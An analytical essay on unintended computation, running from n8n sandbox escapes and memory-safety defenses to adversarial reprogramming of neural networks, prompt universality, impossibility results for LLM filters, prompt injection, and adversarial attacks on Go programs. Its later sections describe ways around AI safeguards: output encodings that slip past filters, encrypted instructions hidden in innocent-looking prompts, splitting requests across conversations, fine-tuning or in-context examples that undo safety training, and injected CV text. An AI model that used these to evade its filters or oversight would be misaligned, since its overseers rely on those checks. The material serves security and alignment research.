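Cohen and Fogel compare the two passes to the snippets in return-oriented programming, which are harmless until an attacker chains them. They present composition as an extension of the weird machine idea, although the 2009 zero-byte certificate attack also depended on two programs that interpreted the same input differently.

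n8n fixed the flaw by removing the second pass, which it turned out not to need. This closed off every harmful input of this kind at once, without anyone having to list them.

The flaw was harder to exploit than Cohen and Fogel's description suggests. According to MITRE's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026), it affected only fields that began with an equals sign, and a designer had no practical reason to type one there. The injected expression could read only data available to the workflow's own expressions, and running commands on the server required a separate sandbox escape. The CVE entry gives the flaw a critical score of 9.5, but n8n's bulletin rates it as high rather than critical.

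### What repeated bypasses prove

Cohen and Fogel call this kind of sandbox "unfixable" and cite the series of escapes as proof, but repeated failures can't prove that a finite list will never be complete. Any one version of JavaScript has a fixed number of node types, and a programmer could write an entry for each. Cohen and Fogel reply that the language keeps growing. That makes the list harder to maintain, but n8n's developers choose which versions of the parser and the runtime they ship, so they could review new syntax before allowing it.

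Even a complete list of node types wouldn't cover everything an attacker can do. The December 24 escape used a function call, one of the 25 types the rewriter handled, and was dangerous because of what the call did. Attackers can combine permitted features in unlimited ways, and by Rice's theorem no checker can decide in general what the resulting program will do.

For the same reason, the number of missing types, 47, is a poor measure of the weird machine. Cohen and Fogel rate 31 of them as low risk and two as critical, and spread syntax is the only one they confirmed as exploitable.

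The run of discoveries is still evidence of how many holes remain. If independent researchers keep finding different holes, many more probably remain, whereas repeated discoveries of the same hole would suggest that few do. The n8n record contains some of both. Çelik and the Pillar researchers both used text templates, but the other routes varied widely. It was therefore reasonable to expect the further escapes that came after February.

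Cohen and Fogel cite vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox. Its maintainers abandoned it in 2023 after repeated escapes, and researchers broke it again after its revival. But Cohen and Fogel chose their examples because the sandboxes had failed, so the examples don't show how often such sandboxes withstand attack.

Even an incomplete defense can be worth having, because many attackers have limited time and skill. A patch also makes existing exploits useless on every server whose owner installs it. In the V8 tests, the sandbox held back even the strongest model on some of the bugs.

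This benefit shrinks as searching takes less effort. Cohen and Fogel found the February escape with the help of a language model that generated expressions to try. They estimate that generating and testing candidates for all 47 missing types would take hours, but the estimate is uncertain because they say they haven't individually tested the other 46.

### Removing states and capabilities

Blocklists allow anything not listed, while allowlists reject it. n8n's rewriter let through expressions containing syntax types for which it had no entry. If it had rejected them, the February escape would have failed, but so would harmless expressions that used spread syntax. New syntax would also have stayed blocked until someone reviewed it. Cohen and Fogel recommend rejecting unlisted types, which resembles LangSec's advice to accept only a small input language.

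An allowlist fails if the things it permits are too powerful. Borkent's *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* gives an example from SCI, a Clojure interpreter that limits which functions a program may use. By default, SCI allows a function that reads an item from an array. When SCI runs on top of JavaScript, the same function can read any property of any value, and a program can use it to reach a function that runs arbitrary JavaScript. CFI has a related weakness, because it is in effect an allowlist of jumps and a data-only attack uses only permitted jumps.

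Memory-safe languages instead remove weird states. Java, Python and the safe part of Rust check each array access against the array's length, and they prevent programs from using memory after releasing it. Trying to write past the end of a buffer causes an error and overwrites nothing. The overflows described by Aleph One and the anonymous Phrack author could not happen in these languages, whatever technique the attacker planned to use next.

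Programs in memory-safe languages often still depend on runtimes and libraries written in C or C++. The language rules also don't prevent hardware faults or weird states that involve no memory corruption. JavaScript is memory-safe, for example, and none of the n8n escapes in the table depended on corrupted memory. Cristian Staicu of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, traced one problem to a check that expected text. TypeScript enforced this only at compile time, so an attacker could supply a different kind of value at run time and bypass the check.

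Isolation removes capabilities, so even if an attacker takes over the code in the sandbox, that code can reach very little. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server has by default run expressions in a V8 isolate since version 2.35.0. A V8 isolate is a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own objects. n8n plans to deprecate the older engine, which lacks this isolation, but the workflow editor in the user's browser still uses it by default.

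Early evidence favors the change. The flaw published on September 8 affected the old engine but not the isolate, according to Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026). The July 22 flaw was also in the old engine, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026). In its advisory on that flaw, reproduced in Corgea's *n8n*, n8n suggested switching to the isolate as a temporary measure.

But the isolate has had a flaw too. Corgea's *n8n* also includes an advisory describing how an expression could reach a built-in object in the main n8n process and tamper with it. To mitigate this, n8n suggested turning the isolate off where possible. The stated effect was denial of service, which is much less serious than running code on the server. The isolate became the default only after July 22, though, so researchers have had little time to attack it in wide use.

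An isolate normally shares a process with the program that created it, so a flaw in the connection between them can expose that program. A separate process gives stronger protection because the operating system enforces the boundary. Cohen and Fogel recommend keeping decrypted passwords in a different process from the expressions. They point to Zapier, another automation platform, which ran users' code in Amazon's Lambda service, away from its own servers. A flaw found there in 2022 arose because users of the same account shared one Lambda environment. The isolation did not fail, and giving each user a separate environment mitigated the problem.

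n8n also offers an engine based on QuickJS, the interpreter that Heelan's AI agents exploited. n8n compiles it to WebAssembly, a format in which a program can directly read and write only the memory assigned to it. If an attacker corrupted the interpreter's memory, the resulting weird machine could not directly touch the rest of the server. The attacker would need another flaw, either in the WebAssembly runtime or in the functions that n8n lets the sandbox call.

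## Do large neural networks contain computation their makers did not intend?

The targets so far have all been programs that somebody wrote. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. Training sets them by running the network on many examples and repeatedly changing each weight slightly to reduce the errors. Programmers understand the code that does the arithmetic, but they can't tell from the weights everything the finished network will do.

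That makes a network a likely place to find unintended computation. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made image classifiers do tasks nobody had trained them for by changing only the inputs and how the attacker reads the outputs. They describe this as an example of networks "behaving like weird machines", though they note that the attacker never gains access to the computer that runs the network.

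### Do the definitions carry over?

Dullien defined weird machines for ordinary software, so applying his terms to a neural network extends them beyond his paper. The result depends on what we choose as the intended machine.

One candidate is the mathematical function that the weights specify. The code that runs a network imitates this function, and unless the code has a bug or the hardware fails, it does so faithfully for every input, however odd. The computer never enters a weird state, so there is no weird machine. (The software that loads and runs networks can have buffer overflows like any other software, but that has nothing to do with what the weights compute.)

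The other candidate for the intended machine is the one the trainers wanted. The weights are then the program, and they may imitate that machine badly. Suppose someone trains a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, to name the object in a photograph. Nobody has decided what it should answer when the image is a handwritten 4 surrounded by colored static. Dullien's intended machine has a correct response to every input, but the machine the trainers wanted has none for the great majority of possible inputs.

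LangSec describes this situation better than state machines do. The trainers intended the inputs to be photographs, but the network accepts any grid of numbers of the right size and always returns a label. The language it accepts is vastly larger than the intended one, and no recognizer checks whether an input belongs to the intended language.

Unlike the earlier weird machines, an image classifier also keeps nothing from one image to the next. An attacker therefore can't build up state over several inputs, as NSO did with its segment commands, and has to send the whole program each time. A language model, by contrast, processes the text so far, including its own output, before adding to it, so the text can serve as memory.

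We can stretch Paykin and colleagues' compiler-based definition of an exploit to cover neural networks by treating an ideal photograph-labeler as the source program and training as the compiler. An attack is then an exploit if no ordinary photograph would make the ideal labeler behave as the attacked network does.

No single answer counts as an exploit, because if a strange image makes the network answer "goldfish", a photograph of a goldfish would have done the same. It makes more sense to compare patterns of answers. Suppose an attacker pastes different digits into one fixed background and the network's label changes with the digit. The ideal labeler would not do that for any fixed photograph. But the attacker could get the same pattern from it by looking at each digit and sending a photograph that gets the corresponding label, though the attacker would then be doing all the digit recognition.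 The stretched definition therefore works only if it limits how much computation the surrounding context may do. Paykin and colleagues' password leak raised a similar problem, since a context that already contained the password could imitate the leak.

Under either definition, "unintended" refers to what the trainers wanted, and that has changed over time. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to redirect a network to new tasks without changing its weights. It groups adversarial reprogramming with prompt tuning, which trains extra input values for a task, and ordinary prompting, in which a user gives instructions or examples. It recommends all of these as efficient ways to adapt large models, because the number of values to adjust depends mainly on the task and hardly on the size of the model. Makers of language models advertise their ability to carry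 out new tasks from a description, whereas the makers of an image classifier never planned for it to sort digits. On the survey's account, both uses rely on the same property of networks, so that property alone isn't enough to determine whether a given use is an exploit.

### A program in a picture frame

Elsayed and colleagues' simplest experiment made ImageNet classifiers count squares. It worked like this:

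1. The attacker takes a picture of 36 by 36 pixels containing between one and ten white squares, and puts it in the middle of a 299-by-299 image.
2. The rest of the image is a frame of colored pixels, the same for every picture. This frame is the program.
3. The attacker gives new meanings to ten of the network's labels. "White shark" means three squares, for instance, and "ostrich" means ten.
4. To find a frame that works, the attacker calculates how each of its pixels affects the probability of the right label, adjusts the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats this many thousands of times.

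The fourth step uses the network's weights, so this attacker knows the target completely. Once the frame exists, the attacker only has to add it to each picture and look up what the answer means, and the network does the rest of the computation.

All six classifiers counted correctly in at least 97.6 percent of cases. With other frames, they recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 95 to 97.5 percent accuracy on digits that had not been used to train the frames. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, their accuracy was only 59 to 69 percent. Elsayed and colleagues also showed that the program can be inconspicuous. They scrambled a digit's pixels and hid them, together with a faint program, inside an ordinary photograph, and the network still sorted the digits, though less accurately.

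A fixed frame can change what a network does with the picture in the middle only because the network is nonlinear. In a purely linear network, an output has the form ax + bp, where x is a pixel of the picture and p is a pixel of the frame, so changing p shifts the output by the same amount for every picture. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, the frame could then push the network toward one answer but couldn't change how it processes the data.

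Real networks have nonlinear steps between their layers. A common one is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Here is an invented network with two ReLU units:

```
output  =  ReLU(x + p)  +  ReLU(-x - p)
```

| Picture pixel x | Output when p = 5 | Output when p = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |

When p is 5, the second unit always gives zero and the output rises with x. When p is −5, the first unit gives zero and the output falls as x rises. The frame pixel selects which unit handles the picture, so it can reverse the network's behavior without changing any weights.

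### Does training put the ability there?

If reprogramming depends on skills the network learned from photographs, it should fail on networks with random weights. Elsayed and colleagues tested six untrained networks, and five of them classified the digits with only 10 to 45 percent accuracy (guessing gives 10). They concluded that the original training matters, but also suggested another explanation, that random weights may be badly scaled.

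Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found evidence for the duller explanation. The networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them according to averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network to set the averages, then froze everything and trained a program. The table shows digit accuracy for the four network designs that both groups tested:

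| Network | Trained on ImageNet (Elsayed) | Untrained (Elsayed) | Untrained, averages set (Englert and Lazić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

The last two columns differ in more than the averages. For these results, Englert and Lazić enlarged each digit to the full size of the image and blended it with the program, giving the digit about 4.6 percent of the weight. They report that blending generally worked better than a frame, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. It does show that an attacker can reprogram a network to read digits even if the network has learned nothing from photographs.

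Their theory explains how random weights can be enough. They consider a network with one layer of ReLU units and a task with two classes. Each class is a pattern of black and white pixels, and each example is a copy of its class's pattern with many pixels flipped at random. By chance, some units in a random network push the output toward the right answer for this task and others push it toward the wrong one. The program leaves the helpful units alone and drives the sums in the unhelpful ones far below zero, so that ReLU outputs zero for them. An input with this effect exists as long as the network has no more units than input pixels. Englert and Lazić prove that the expected accuracy then approaches 100 percent as the input size grows, within certain limits on the number of units and the difficulty of the task.

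This is the clearest case of unintended computation in the section, since nobody intended the random weights to compute anything. It is also the least alarming, because the network supplies many arbitrary units and the attacker's program selects among them.

Englert and Lazić also prove that training can remove this flexibility. They consider the same kind of network after endless training on cleanly separated data, where examples of one class all point in roughly the same direction and examples of the other class point elsewhere. Every unit that remains active becomes a copy of one of two detectors. This leaves a program almost nothing to select from, and for some new tasks no program does noticeably better than guessing.

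The result covers only tasks that run against the direction the network has learned, and it assumes that the meanings of the two output labels are fixed. An attacker who sees the task first could swap the labels, and the proof would no longer apply. Englert and Lazić leave an experimental test of the effect to later work.

### When reprogramming fails

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried fourteen combinations of network and task. They expected a network that reads Chinese digits to be easy to reprogram for Arabic ones, because the two jobs are so similar. It turned out to be one of the hardest cases. The ranges below cover the two networks tested on each pair of tasks:

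| What the network was trained on | New task | Accuracy after reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Chinese digits | 97–98% |
| ImageNet photographs | Arabic digits | 90–91% |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 45–49% |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 19–22% |
| Nothing | Chinese digits | 9–29% |
| Nothing | Arabic digits | 12–21% |

Zheng and colleagues' explanation uses gradients. For each digit image, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how changing each frame pixel would affect the error on that image. The attacker needs one frame for all images, so it helps if their gradients agree. To measure agreement, the researchers average the gradients, add up the sizes of the entries in the average, and divide by the typical total for a single image. Suppose two images have gradients (3, −2) and (1, 4). Their average is (2, 1), which totals 3, while each gradient on its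 own totals 5. The agreement is 3/5 rather than 1 because the gradients have opposite signs at the second pixel.

Agreement correlates almost perfectly with accuracy (0.98) when measured after the attacker has finished the frame, but it doesn't significantly predict success when measured beforehand. Two of the failures, both with networks trained on Chinese digits, started with the highest agreement, about 92 percent. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation afterward is unsurprising and that it's unclear how anyone could use it to predict a result. Zheng and colleagues also observe more broadly, and probably more usefully, that reprogramming works best when a large network has learned something complicated and the new task is simple. A large network trained on a simple dataset may compute only a simple function, which gives the attacker less computation to reuse.

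Failing to reprogram a network with one method doesn't show that the network can't be reprogrammed, though. Zheng and colleagues tried to reprogram an untrained EfficientNet to read Arabic digits and got 11.8 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. A year later, Englert and Lazić got 91.8 percent from an untrained network of the same family.

### Prompts as programs

Elsayed and colleagues speculated that networks with memory would be more interesting targets. An attacker might find one input that makes such a network add 1 to a counter, another that makes it subtract 1, and a third that makes it move to a different part of its input if the counter is zero. These three operations are enough for any computation. In software, they would be called weird instructions. Elsayed and colleagues did not build such a machine, but later researchers proved related results about language models.

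A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces the next one. It adds this token to the sequence and repeats the process with the longer sequence. The text it starts from is the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each step uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that there is a single transformer that can compute anything computable if it gets the right prompt. They build it by hand as an interpreter for a tiny programming language, whose programs read and write 0s and 1s on two tapes. A program that flips the current cell of tape A takes five lines:

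| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A?3 | If the cell contains 1, go to line 3 |
| 1 | A1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | # | Stop |
| 3 | A0 | Write 0 |
| 4 | # | Stop |

The prompt contains these instructions, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of its steps. If the cell contains 1, the transformer records that the condition held and that the program jumped three lines ahead, wrote 0 and stopped. To read a cell later, the transformer counts the left and right moves in the log to locate the head, then finds the last time it wrote there.

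The log is essential. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier result that transformers of fixed size can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s if they answer without intermediate steps. With a log, the number of steps is reasonable, but every instruction adds at least one token. A computation of a million instructions therefore needs a log of at least a million tokens, and the transformer must be able to look back over all of it. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a form of attention that picks out the single best match, or splits evenly between ties. Qiu and colleagues show that limited precision is enough, but the number of digits required still grows slowly with the length of the computation.

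The main limitation for our question is that Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights so that it could run any program, much as Intel designs processors to do. The theorem does not establish whether training produces such a network.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, work with a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They use an old model of computation called a Lag system, which keeps its memory in a string of symbols. At each step it looks at the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first. If every rule just copies the first symbol to the end, the string goes round in a circle:

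```
a b c   →   b c a   →   c a b   →   a b c
```

The system can reach any part of its memory by rotating the string. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. They then found a single prompt with which Gemini gives the right response for each rule.

This finite test supports the claim of universal computation because the model's response depends only on the prompt and the two symbols, and the experimenters set the model to give the same response every time. The 2,027 checks therefore cover every step of every computation the machine could perform, however long it runs.

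The two results make different assumptions:

| | Qiu and colleagues | Schuurmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Built by hand for the proof | Trained commercial model |
| Memory | A log of unlimited length, all of it visible to the network | A string of unlimited length outside the network, which sees two symbols at a time |
| Exactness | Exact arithmetic, or precision that grows with the computation | The same response to the same input, every time |

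Schuurmans and colleagues call their model "unaided" because earlier work had used extra software to interpret the model's replies, but something outside the model still has to store the string, pass in the next pair and add the reply to the end. The model does the job of a lookup table with 2,027 entries. If a clerk with a printed list of the rules replaced it, the system would still be universal. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini can follow a long set of rules without a mistake, which is something Google wants it to do.

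Computing this way would also be very inefficient. Moving the Turing machine's head one position to the right takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 symbols, that one move takes on the order of a billion calls to the model. As with the ELF loader, we can infer little from universality about what an attacker gains.

### Prompts that no person would write

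The universality results use prompts that a person wrote. Researchers can also use an algorithm to search for prompts, much as Elsayed and colleagues searched for a frame, and the prompts it finds often look like gibberish. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) examined what such prompts do inside two small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b.

The task was to complete facts, such as which continent a place is on. A human prompt might be "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and the model has to supply Y. For the larger model, the search produced "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", which did better than the human prompt. Kervadec and colleagues also tested prompts made of arbitrary vectors, lists of numbers like those that normally represent tokens inside the model. These vectors match no words, so nobody could type them,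 but they did best.

| Kind of prompt | Accuracy, OPT-350m | Accuracy, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Found by search, made of tokens | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Found by search, made of vectors | 54.9% | 58.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the machine-made prompts. The search algorithms had up to 1,000 training examples for each kind of fact, so they could fit the prompts to common answers as well as find effective wording. The gibberish prompt above contains one of the possible answers.

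Kervadec and colleagues found that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was roughly 70 times higher for the machine-made token prompts than for the human ones. They also recorded which internal units each prompt activated and measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could use the activity in any layer to distinguish the two kinds. Human prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers (a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66), but there was almost no such relationship between human and machine-made prompts.

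Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural language. If so, training on English produced machinery for handling strings that hardly ever occur in English, which would be a good example of unintended computation. But gibberish consists of different tokens from English, so we should expect it to activate different units even if the model has no separate pathway for it. To show that the pathway is real, someone would have to find the units that gibberish depends on, switch them off, and check that ordinary prompts still work. The overlap between kinds of prompt was also somewhat higher in the larger model, and they say the difference may shrink as models grow, though both of their models are tiny by today's standards.

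However the models reached their answers, they produced true facts from their training text, as a language model should when asked for them. In adversarial reprogramming, by contrast, the answers served a purpose the trainers had never considered.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say a network contains hidden computation may mean that an attacker can steer it to another task, that it can run any program, or that its weights hold some specific dangerous ability. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

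Elsayed and colleagues demonstrated steering in image classifiers, and it is now an everyday way of using language models. But steering a network to a task doesn't show that the network already contained the knowledge the task requires, because the program may have supplied it. In the digit experiment with Inception V3, the program is a frame with about 266,000 adjustable numbers, which the attacker tuned on labeled digits. That many numbers can hold plenty of information about what digits look like. Two results suggest that much of the information came from the frame. Untrained networks can do the task, and trained networks do it about as well when the attacker scrambles the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that nothing learned about the shapes in photographs can help.

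The claim that a network can run any program has been proved for a specially built transformer and demonstrated for Gemini with an outside memory. This ability is little evidence of what information a network contains. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody can extract a secret from it that was never stored there. Likewise, a language model that can run any program can carry out a dangerous procedure step by step if the prompt describes each step, but then the attacker already had the procedure.

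The third claim depends on how much of the answer came from the weights. We can test this roughly by comparing the size of the program with the size of what it elicits. Kervadec and colleagues' prompts each consist of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,265, so each can carry at most 78 bits. Specifying the correct continent for 1,000 places would take about 2,800 bits if the seven continents were equally common. A five-token prompt can indicate that the question is about continents, and perhaps which answer is most common, but it can't contain all the answers. If the model gets many more places right than it would by always giving the most common answer, the knowledge must be in the weights. We can't draw the same conclusion for the picture frame, because it has room for millions of bits.

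By this test, the experiment on facts is the most relevant to dangerous abilities, although all its facts were harmless. The larger model completed 29 percent of the facts with prompts written by people and 46 percent with machine-made tokens. Even allowing for the advantage of training examples, this suggests that evaluators who ask in plain English can underestimate what a model's weights contain. An evaluator who concludes from one poor answer to a dangerous question that the model lacks the information may be making the same mistake as someone who declares a target safe after trying one exploit.

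Dangerous knowledge doesn't have to involve a weird machine. A language model that has learned chemistry from textbooks can probably use much the same knowledge to explain a poison as to explain a medicine. Its makers wanted it to learn chemistry, but they did not want certain people to get certain answers. This resembles Poll's bookshop attack, in which the browser worked as designed.

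## Can blocking inputs remove unintended computation from a neural network?

A developer who wants a language model to answer chemistry questions, but not to explain poisons to everyone who asks, can put filters around it. An input filter checks each prompt and rejects some before they reach the model. An output filter checks the model's answers before the user sees them. Strictly speaking, neither removes unintended computation, because the weights stay the same and the network can still compute whatever it could before. A filter can only block some of the ways users can reach that computation, so its practical value depends on whether it blocks enough of them.

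### What the theorems rule out

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can guarantee the removal of unintended computation from a neural network. They first apply Rice's theorem to the programs that prompts and answers can contain. They admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are finite.

Their second argument does cover finite texts. If a filter forbids a text, it should also forbid any coded version that the user can decode, since the user ends up with the same information. Now suppose that the model can apply any code the user asks for, and that the filter sees only the answer. Take a model with four possible answers and a filter that forbids only D. The user and the model might agree to swap A and D:

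```
what the model would have answered    A    B    C    D
what the filter sees                  D    B    C    A
```

A filter can't determine from the answer A whether the user will read it as A or, having swapped the two letters, as D. The user could have swapped D with B or C instead, so any answer could mean D. A filter that must never let D through in any form therefore has to block every answer.

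This rules out a perfect filter, but an imperfect one can still be useful. The argument also assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and answer together, which could detect the request for a code. It also doesn't cover filters that inspect the model's internals.

Their third argument is that a harmful whole can consist of harmless parts, and a user can ask for the parts in separate conversations, so that no filter sees them together. n8n's web forms had a similar weakness, since each of the two passes was safe alone. In the extreme case, a filter that allows only two different answers lets through one bit per question. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would then take 8,000 questions, provided the input filter accepts them. For ordinary combinations, the user must also know how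 the parts fit together, which is sometimes what the user needed to find out.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove something stronger about input filters, though only for a specially built model. Their filter doesn't merely fall short of perfection. It can hardly do better than guess. The construction works like this:

1. Start with a program that writes varied, innocent prompts by making random choices.
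2. Replace the random bits behind those choices with an encrypted instruction. Encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompts look just like the innocent ones.
3. Build a model that recovers the bits from the prompt, works out the key, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. If the decryption fails, as it does for a truly innocent prompt, the model answers normally.

The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Whoever created the puzzle knows two primes that multiply to n, and can use them to take a shortcut. Here is a tiny version, with n = 77 = 7 × 11 and ten squarings of 2:

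```
slow way    2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16
shortcut    (7 - 1) × (11 - 1) = 60
            2^10 = 1024, which leaves 4 when divided by 60
            2^4 = 16
```

The number 77 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. Without the factors, the solver has to do every squaring in turn, and extra processors don't help. Ball and colleagues choose a number of squarings that the model has time to finish but the filter doesn't.

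The proof therefore assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter safe. If the model holds a secret key, the proof doesn't need the speed assumption and covers any filter that runs in polynomial time, which in practice means any filter that can't break the encryption. They also extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, as long as a certain kind of hidden watermark survives the rewriting.

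Their theorem on output filters is less persuasive. It holds even for a filter that uses more computing power than the model, but only because they define harm so that nobody can recognize it in advance. Under their definition, an answer is harmful if it conceals a puzzle that only the outside world will ever solve. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize.

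Ball and colleagues call their model's behavior contrived, and their theorem proves only that such a model can exist. They nevertheless conclude that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". The proof shows that no weaker filter works for every model, but a developer needs one that works for a particular model. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that was considered theoretical until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The example is fair, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the theoretical weaknesses that were never exploited.

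If the model is more capable than the filter and can interpret a text that the filter can't, the filter has to block or allow the text without evaluating its content.

### A prompt has no separate place for data

Ball and colleagues had to build a vulnerable model, but Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that ordinary language models are vulnerable because of the same ability that makes them useful. This ability is in-context learning, which lets a model pick up a task from its prompt without any change to the weights. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with French translations, followed by another English sentence, the model will translate that one too.

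Research on small transformers suggests that in-context learning resembles training, with the network in effect adjusting itself to the examples as it reads them. In one experiment with actual training, about 100 further examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, after which it gave harmful answers over 99 percent of the time. Millière combines these findings to argue that if a prompt acts like a short period of training, it can also undo safety training temporarily. Models that accept longer prompts would then be easier to subvert, because their prompts can hold more examples.

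As Millière says, most of the evidence for the resemblance comes from toy models, and he has only a hypothesis about prompts that contain instructions but no examples. His argument is also about models that have to enforce their own restrictions. It applies less directly to a separate filter, which doesn't need to follow instructions in the text it checks.

In these cases, the user is the attacker, but in prompt injection, a third party places text in data that the model will read, and the model follows that text as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in their CV that makes a recruiter's model recommend them.

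Many security engineers think of this as a new form of SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls that comparison dangerous. He is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as part of a command. A language model has no equivalent:

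```
database          query     SELECT * FROM Users WHERE Name = ?
                  data      whatever the visitor typed

language model    prompt    the developer's instructions and the
                            visitor's text, in one sequence of tokens
```

LangSec's remedy for injection doesn't help here because it requires a grammar that separates data from commands, and English has none. Developers can put markers around outside text or train the model to give that text less weight, and David C says such measures make attacks harder. He is more skeptical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

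He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he thinks there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He doesn't offer a proof, and his reasoning applies to current models, which handle all tokens alike. It doesn't rule out a model designed to keep instructions and data apart.

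### Defended Go programs

The board game Go is a favorable place to test defenses. An attacker can make only legal moves, so each turn they must choose one of at most 361 points on the board or pass. In LangSec's terms, the input language is very simple and the recognizer is very strict. The best programs also play far better than any human.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, still lost 97 percent of its games to an attacking program that amateurs could beat. The attacker won by steering KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), some of whom had trained that attacker, tested three defenses against this "cyclic" attack in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They then trained new attackers against each defended program. These attackers could use its network to evaluate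 any position but had no access to its weights.

For the first defense, KataGo's developer had started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions that showed the attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

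The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, which would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer won two of three games against Go professionals.

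The table shows the new attackers' results. "Visits" measures how far the program looks ahead before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits or more, but the transformer needs about 32,768 visits to match top human players.

| Defense | New attacker | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
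| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with positions from those two attackers added (May 2024 version) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | The attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was a new kind, KataGo gave up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from capturing in return. The other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. It had learned to recognize particular positions but not what they have in common.

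Even without new training, the original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, so the convolutional network doesn't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never encounter the kind of position the attacker exploits.

In these results, the defense seems to block one kind of attack at a time, but it also makes attacks harder to develop. The undefended program lost 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4 percent at that level, and its progress had stalled after the equivalent of 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor. But the attacker from the last round won ten times as often against the same program at 65,536 visits, so the 4 percent reflects the limits of one attacker.

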